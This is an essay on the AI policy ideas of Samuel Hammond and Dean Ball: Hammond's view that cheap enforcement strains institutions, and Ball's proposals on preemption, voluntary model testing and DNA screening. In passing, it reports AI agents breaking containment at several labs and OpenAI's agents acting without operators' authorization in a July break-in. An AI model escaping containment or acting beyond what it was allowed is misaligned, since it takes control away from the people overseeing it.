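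On December 6, 2023, Hammond told Congress how to avoid the default path. In *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2023), he compared the danger to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by flooding it with requests. With AI, people could flood agencies in a similar way just by using their rights as they ordinarily would. For example, AI agents could file and appeal requests for government records faster than any agency could answer them. The FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, and Hammond thought it plainly could not handle 500 or 5,000 under its existing procedures.

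His remedies included approving common AI services once for the whole government, as the FedRAMP program already does for cloud computing. He wanted the White House to find out which of almost 3 million federal jobs were most exposed to AI. The roughly 30 lawyers who police competition in health care at the Federal Trade Commission could use language models to search the tens of thousands of emails they now read themselves. Congress could use similar tools to monitor agencies in almost real time, an idea he called "Inspector General-GPT".

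But Hammond did not think new tools would be enough. He wanted reform at the level of "firmware", the basic software built into a device. His 2024 *Ninety Five Theses on AI* lists what this would cover: the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies. An AI assistant does little to help an FDA official if the law still requires the same slow sequence of trials.

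In the theses, Hammond also called for close oversight of the few companies trying to build AGI, with safety tests and disclosures for training runs that cost more than $100 million. He combined this with broad deregulation almost everywhere else, an unusual pairing. He reasoned that legislatures write laws expecting imperfect enforcement, so if AI makes enforcement cheap, all existing laws become stricter unless someone loosens them. For example, a speed limit that most drivers break now and then becomes much harsher if a camera fines them every time.

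The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to each thesis. He agreed with 71, disagreed with 23 and was undecided on one, but put his agreement at about 60 percent after excluding statements that were close to plain fact or hedged with "may". He strongly supported oversight of the leading companies and the point about enforcement. He also agreed that giving everyone powerful AI could lead to more surveillance, because the public would demand protection from how others might use it.

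Hammond wanted Congress to become as productive as it was under Franklin Roosevelt. Mowshowitz saw no prospect of that and hoped Congress would get a few big things right and let the executive branch react to the rest. Hammond thought people could enjoy the benefits of advanced AI without ever building a unified superintelligence, while Mowshowitz expected that building one would be extremely difficult to avoid. Mowshowitz also rejected the claim that technological unemployment is possible only if market capitalism collapses, since AI could take a person's job and then take the new job that would have replaced it.

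The closest thing to a trial of Hammond's reforms has been DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in 2025. Hammond had thought that staying in the narrow corridor would require something like it, free of the political constraints that usually block reform. By mid-2025 he was calling it "a huge mixed bag". It was fixing basic problems, such as incompatible file systems at the Department of Health and Human Services, but it had also served to restore presidential control over the bureaucracy. This is a problem for his theory as well as for DOGE, because the constraints that slow reform also help society keep the state in check, and removing them can push a country toward the despotic side of the corridor.

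### Hammond's position in 2026

Hammond still held the core of the theory in February 2026, when the research group Forethought interviewed him for its podcast, *ForeCast* (2026). The episode's summary includes the flooding of courts and regulators and the collapse of transaction costs, which could push countries toward "privatising the nation-state". It also makes a stronger claim about enforcement, that perfect enforcement of existing laws would be "effectively totalitarian".

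His model for a better outcome is Estonia, which he describes as running its government like an API, the interface one program uses to request services from another. He also discussed whether the social democracy of the last century was a product of its technology, and why states after AGI might look "more like Dubai than Denmark". A listener commenting on Forethought's page for the episode objected to Hammond's favorable description of the United Arab Emirates. The country probably supports the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan, which by some estimates killed about 60,000 people in the city of El Fasher. The objection applies beyond the Emirates, because a rich state that provides excellent services but does not answer to its people is outside the narrow corridor.

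Hammond's tone on alignment has changed. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), published on August 12, takes its title from Goethe's poem about an apprentice who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Hammond wrote that the poem "captures the current state of AI alignment". He pointed out that the July break-in was not an isolated case, since Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had also reported AIs breaking containment. In May, he had argued in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously* (2026) that he could no longer rule out subjective experience in modern AI agents.

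He has also returned to the possibility of a sudden jump in AI's abilities. In his 2023 forecast, he assumed that shortages of data and computing power would prevent AGI from causing one immediately. He was less confident in the theses, where he warned that "slow take-offs eventually become hard". His Foundation for American Innovation biography lists a September 2026 essay, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which he wrote for a University of Cambridge program on AI policy. Such an explosion would leave governments far less time to adapt than the two decades in his forecast.

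### Does cheaper monitoring shrink the state?

Hammond's own historical evidence suggests that the bureaucracy grows when officials become easier to monitor. In the second essay he cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. Railroads and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, so the economists could compare how the government grew as communications improved. They found that the bureaucracy grew partly because politicians could keep a closer watch on distant officials. Before that, politicians had relied on small networks of people they trusted. "Inspector General-GPT" would also make officials easier to monitor, so if the pattern holds, Hammond's reform would produce a larger bureaucracy.

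As further examples, he writes that the printing press led to civil wars but ultimately to stronger nation-states, and that the Industrial Revolution arrived with "big government".

Under Coase's theory, AI could either move services to private contracts or keep them in public agencies, because it lowers costs for both. Suppose a service costs $10 per person to organize through private contracts and $6 through a public agency, so the agency provides it. If AI cuts the private cost to $2 and the public cost to $4, the service goes private. But if the agency uses AI well enough to cut its own cost to $1, the service stays public. Uber won because private costs fell and the taxi commissions did not change, whereas the telegraph enlarged the state because the government used it too.

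Hammond therefore has to show that governments will adopt AI much more slowly than companies, or that the law will stop governments from using it. The first is plausible for American courts and agencies. The second is weaker, because a government that is not allowed to collect certain information can often buy it from a company that does. Hammond has not settled on one answer. A chapter of his October 2023 interview with the Future of Life Institute is titled "AI will decrease state power", but in mid-2025 he said that some kind of surveillance state was probably inevitable.

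Both could come true in the same country. A government might be able to see almost everything its citizens do and still take years to approve a drug. Events in 2026 fit this combination better than a simple retreat of the state. The executive order that Transformer described gives federal agencies early access to frontier models, so officials can see more, but it does not relieve overloaded courts.

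### Could this state run the safety project?

In Hammond's forecast, by the late 2030s the US government cannot build its own cloud computing system and hires companies such as Amazon and SpaceX for projects on the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo programs. Such a government could not run the research facilities he had proposed in May 2023. He could reply that the project was urgent because Washington was still able to do it. Companies would also have supplied much of the expertise.

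Hammond made that reply harder to defend in 2025, when he told the Center for Humane Technology that it would be "very dangerous" for the federal government to build AI in a secret data center, and that companies would move much faster than the Department of Defense. He stressed that his own proposal had been for AI safety, but it too had included top secret data centers. He also said that the government does best as a "fast follower", which lets companies try a technology first and then adopts what works. But the project was meant to study dangerous models years ahead of the companies, which a follower cannot do.

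The oversight in the theses requires much less state capacity. Hammond counted only two or three American companies in the race to superintelligence, and an agency with a few hundred capable people could test their models and read their disclosures even while the courts and the FDA fell behind. The agency would depend on the companies for access and much of its technical knowledge, so it would need the legal power to demand both. The voluntary testing that Hammond favored by 2026 would not provide that power.

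## Ball's proposals at FAI and what government did with them

Ball is warier than Hammond of giving the government power over AI. Most of his proposals are meant to make AI companies accountable without an agency that licenses their models.

In its report on the second quarter of 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation links Ball's arguments to an executive order, a set of testing agreements, a draft bill and a Justice Department lawsuit. All four resemble something he proposed, but officials could have reached the same ideas without him, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that he influenced them.

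### From Mercatus to the White House

Ball appears to have done only a small share of his work with FAI before he entered government. He held his main post at the Mercatus Center. The center's *Dean W. Ball* lists papers Mercatus published on deepfakes, state AI policy and materials science, along with many posts from his own newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball's *Biography* names FAI as one of seven organizations that have published his policy research.

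*Putting Private AI Governance Into Action* describes Ball's main idea of that period. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to have one of these bodies audit and certify them, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. The commission could withdraw the license of a body that ignored violations, which matters because developers would choose their own certifier and might prefer a lenient one. The scheme would therefore still need competent officials, though fewer than direct regulation would.

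At the White House, Ball was the main drafter of the AI Action Plan, which called for less regulation, more data centers and power supply, and a stronger position against foreign competitors. It also told federal agencies to consider withholding money from states with burdensome AI laws. In a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he criticized the plan as closer to three dozen objectives than one strategy and regretted leaving out detailed uses of AI, such as hospital record-keeping. He considered the plan 30 to 40 percent complete, with progress on nuclear energy, connections to the power grid and military use.

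Ball explained the politics behind his later proposals in *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), an essay on the Foundation for American Innovation's website. He described a "fundamental and irreconcilable tension" between his libertarianism and his conservatism. He is a libertarian on most policy questions, and he sees the state as "a kind of tragic necessity" that people tolerate because civilization depends on it. He is intrigued by the possibility that AI could one day perform enough of the state's core functions to change this. His conservatism seems to show in his trust in old institutions, above all the courts. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* treats his work as the leading example of the dilemmas AI creates for free-market Republicans.

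### A federal statute

On October 2, 2025, Ball proposed a federal AI law in *Be It Enacted*, a post on Hyperdimensional that the Foundation for American Innovation also carried. He wrote the bill himself, as the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It would require two kinds of disclosure:

- **Safety.** Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous three years would publish their safety frameworks. These would name the dangerous abilities they test for, their safeguards, and the conditions under which they would stop training or releasing a model.
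- **Behavior.** Companies with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States would publish a "model specification", a document describing how they want their models to behave and how they protect children. Makers of language models designed for children would have to do the same.

Ball used two thresholds because different kinds of companies pose different risks. A great many people use Character.AI's companion chatbots, but the company probably spends too little on research to reach the first threshold. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research but plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence.

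The Federal Trade Commission could penalize companies for failing to publish, but the bill would not set safety standards for their models. People harmed by AI could sue under the common law, the rules judges have built up through past cases. Ball had earlier wanted to shield certified companies from some of those suits, and he acknowledged a "change of heart".

In exchange, the bill offered companies preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. It would bar states for three years from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning pricing algorithms, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. States could still regulate how a therapist or a school uses AI, and their general laws on consumer protection and civil rights would still apply. Because the bill would stop states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, it might suspend parts of SB 53, the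 California law on which Ball modeled his own safety disclosures.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. FAI describes it as "structured like" Ball's proposal. The comparison below uses Transformer's account of the draft.

| | Ball's bill | Obernolte-Trahan draft |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Safety frameworks and model specifications | Rules similar to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
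| Outside audits | Companies disclose whether and how they use them | Compulsory and regular, by organizations that CAISI licenses |
| Preemption | Three years, for rules on developers in four subject areas | Three years, for all state laws on the "development" of models |

Ball's bill and the draft are most alike in their three-year period and the line they draw between developing AI and using it. The transparency rules are weaker evidence of influence, because both texts resemble California's law. The audits are closer to Ball's private governance idea than to his bill, but Illinois had also just passed a law requiring audits. A Trahan aide told Transformer that the final bill would require companies to do whatever their auditors considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. Neither the aide nor Transformer credited Ball with any part of the draft.

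Preemption is the most disputed part of both texts. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the Obernolte-Trahan draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. Transformer pointed out that the preemption might block state bills on child safety without replacing them. It would also stop states from tightening their frontier safety laws, leaving that to Congress, which had not yet passed a frontier safety law.

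Ball had anticipated some of this, accepting Bullock's earlier point that preemption works best where people agree on the right rules, and that they do not agree about AI. But he argued that this disagreement was a reason to wait. He said states were regulating a new technology before anyone understood it, partly out of frustration at their failure to regulate social media, and that the number of laws would slow AI down even if they did not conflict. The analyst Anton Leicht defended the Obernolte-Trahan draft differently, arguing that it would start building the federal institutions that AI urgently needs and that waiting for a better bill would lose time.

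By June 2026 Ball had weakened his own case. He praised the states as laboratories and noted that California, New York and Illinois were converging on similar transparency rules. He thought the real patchwork problem was laws such as Illinois' ban on AI mental-health services. That view supports overriding a few badly designed laws but is a poor reason to freeze state rules on frontier safety. Three years is also a long time to freeze rules for a technology that changes this fast.

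### The Colorado lawsuit

Ball also wanted the Justice Department to challenge the state AI laws he considered most clearly unconstitutional. According to FAI, his leading example was Colorado's SB 24-205, a law against "algorithmic discrimination" that he saw as a way of importing the European Union's AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. FAI says this was the first time the department had tried to invalidate a state AI law.

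The department argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, it objected that the law compels developers to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics and also lets them discriminate to promote diversity. Officials gave similar reasons for joining the lawsuit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon objecting to laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Neither Dhillon nor David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, mentioned Ball.

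Trump's order to challenge state AI laws explains the government's intervention more simply than Ball's influence does. He gave the order to the Justice Department in December 2025, and in January the department announced a task force to carry it out, as the Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* recounts. Colorado's law was an obvious target, since even the governor who signed it had warned that it might burden businesses. State lawmakers were already working on a narrower replacement, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Ball may have helped make the law notorious among conservatives, but the department did not need his advice to choose it.

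### Voluntary testing

Ball's best-known proposal was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company limited it to selected users. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. The White House began considering a review system for new models. On May 5, 2026, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the president probably lacked the authority to make such reviews compulsory. Lawfare published the article with an author note that still listed Ball's old position at Mercatus, and the Foundation for American Innovation republished it.

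The most plausible legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden had used to require AI testing. It lets the president put defense contracts first, support the production of critical goods and collect information about industry. Ball and Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, thought none of these powers clearly covered forcing a company to hand over a model. They proposed a voluntary process that needed no new law:

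1. A developer gives CAISI a model with significant new abilities two or three weeks before release.
2. CAISI tests it with published evaluations and warns the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) of any serious threat.
3. CISA's director decides whether a "specific significant incident" is likely to occur imminently, which would unlock an existing emergency fund.
4. CISA spends the money on helping governments and companies find and fix their weaknesses.

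Ball and Frazier expected companies to cooperate to avoid bad publicity if a model released without testing caused an attack, and because cooperation might prevent a stricter law. The third step is legally doubtful, since the release of a powerful model is not obviously a "specific" incident. Ball and Frazier thought it would probably qualify, which is a generous reading, although they had just rejected generous readings of the Defense Production Act.

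CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on the day the article appeared. FAI says the agreements delivered what Ball had urged, but the article cannot have prompted them. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been giving the government models to test before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida.

The executive order's history is better documented. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House invited company leaders to a signing in May, then canceled it about three hours before it was due to start, after Sacks called Trump to object. The draft allowed a review of up to 90 days. They noted that it resembled the "kick the tires" period, though Frazier had helped invent that proposal. Trump signed a revised order on June 2, with a voluntary review of up to 30 days. Transformer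 credited the revival to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

FAI says the order "reflects the case Dean has made", but Ball opposed it. He called it "a mistake" that prepared the way for licensing, and objected strongly to the government's decision to classify the details. His plan relied on CAISI and published tests, while the order gave the leading role to the National Security Agency and secret tests. He worried that officials would test models the public did not know existed against standards that nobody could disclose. He may have helped make voluntary review respectable, but the White House was considering a review before he wrote, and Sacks and Trump had their own reasons for keeping it voluntary.

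Lawfare reported that the administration changed course within two weeks of signing the order. With about 90 minutes' notice, it imposed export controls on frontier models, and Anthropic withdrew its Fable model. Ball argued that voluntary testing had become an approval system in which no company knew what it had to do, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. He now wanted government-certified auditors to check each company against its own safety framework, a return to something like private governance. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he added that delays are costly because a developer makes most of its money from a model in the few months before competitors catch up.

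Supporters of compulsory testing drew the opposite lesson from the government's improvisation. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, pointed out that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. He also argued that CAISI's $15 million budget was too small for systematic testing. A writer at Just Security thought the June order created a sound basis for reviewing models but undermined it by leaving participation optional.

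Ball has two main replies. He told 80,000 Hours that by regulating early we could "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the future people fear. He also thinks society learns to handle new abilities through millions of people working out what to do, and that a small circle of officials would therefore make worse decisions. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, partly supported him when she suggested to Encode that advisory access before release could be better than a veto.

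These replies work better against a government veto than against compulsory testing. A law could require every company to submit its models for testing without letting officials block a release. It could also require the tests to be published and limit how long they delay a release, which would protect companies from the improvised controls that Ball condemned. Voluntary testing is weakest when a company has most to gain from skipping it, for example when a rival is about to release a similar model.

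### Compulsory DNA screening

Ball does favor compulsion in one area, the production of DNA and RNA. He, Graves and Josh Wentzel, a senior fellow at FAI, led an open letter asking Congress to require manufacturers to screen orders for genetic material that could help make a biological weapon, and to keep records. The letter warned that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept such weapons out of reach. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

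This fits Ball's general view better than it may appear to, because the rule would apply to a physical product at a single point of sale and leave AI development alone. Voluntary screening also leaves a gap, since a terrorist can buy from a company that does not screen, but an AI company that skips testing creates much the same gap. Ball seems to treat the two cases differently because officials can describe a dangerous DNA sequence more precisely than a dangerous model, and can check an order without controlling a whole industry.

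### The move to OpenAI

The Revolving Door Project, which tracks people who move between government and business, criticized Ball's new job at OpenAI. Its entry on him in the series *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), published a month after he started, records his industry affiliation and his ties to the administration. The concern is understandable because Ball was the main drafter of the government's AI strategy and joined one of the companies most affected by it less than a year after leaving the White House.

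In the June interview, Ball said the leading AI companies had become a new "center of political and economic power" and that he could not understand them properly from outside. He said the most important decisions would increasingly concern models that companies use internally, before any rule triggered by a public release applies. His team, he said, would look six to twelve months ahead and work with technical staff, while a separate department handled lobbying.

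The evidence does not suggest that Ball shaped his FAI proposals to please his future employer, OpenAI. In June, OpenAI called for compulsory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models, though without giving CAISI the power to block those models. This was stricter than the voluntary process Ball had proposed a month earlier.

Ball kept the right to publish his own views on AI policy, and OpenAI did not ask to review the interview before it came out. OpenAI's new blog, which he launched with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), carries a notice that posts give only their authors' opinions. In that post he cited the July break-in by OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI can act in ways its operators never authorized, and wrote that no company should control the economy. So he can discuss his employer's failures in public, though readers can't know what he chooses to leave out.

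### "The Silent Consensus"

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI's blog published Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he used the phrase for the belief, which he finds across the AI industry, that machines will surpass people and take increasing control of companies and governments. He told the audience that he rejects "the forfeiture of human primacy" and argued that people in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

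In his August post, Ball explains what he fears would follow. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials to run the state and workers to pay taxes, which gives ordinary people some power over them. If machines did all three jobs, a government could stay in power without its people's cooperation, even if it still held elections. He proposes a balance of power in which no person, company or government can dominate the rest. This goes beyond his FAI proposals, which mostly concern how governments should treat AI companies, and brings him closer to Hammond's concern with keeping state and society in balance.

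Ball's main evidence against the consensus is that its supporters expected faster change. He argued that someone told five or ten years ago what today's AI can do would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is a fair point about speed, but it does not show where the process will end, because companies may be slow to reorganize around a new technology. According to The Harvard Crimson, Ball admitted he might be wrong. He thinks liberalism may have to give up many of its basic principles if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.
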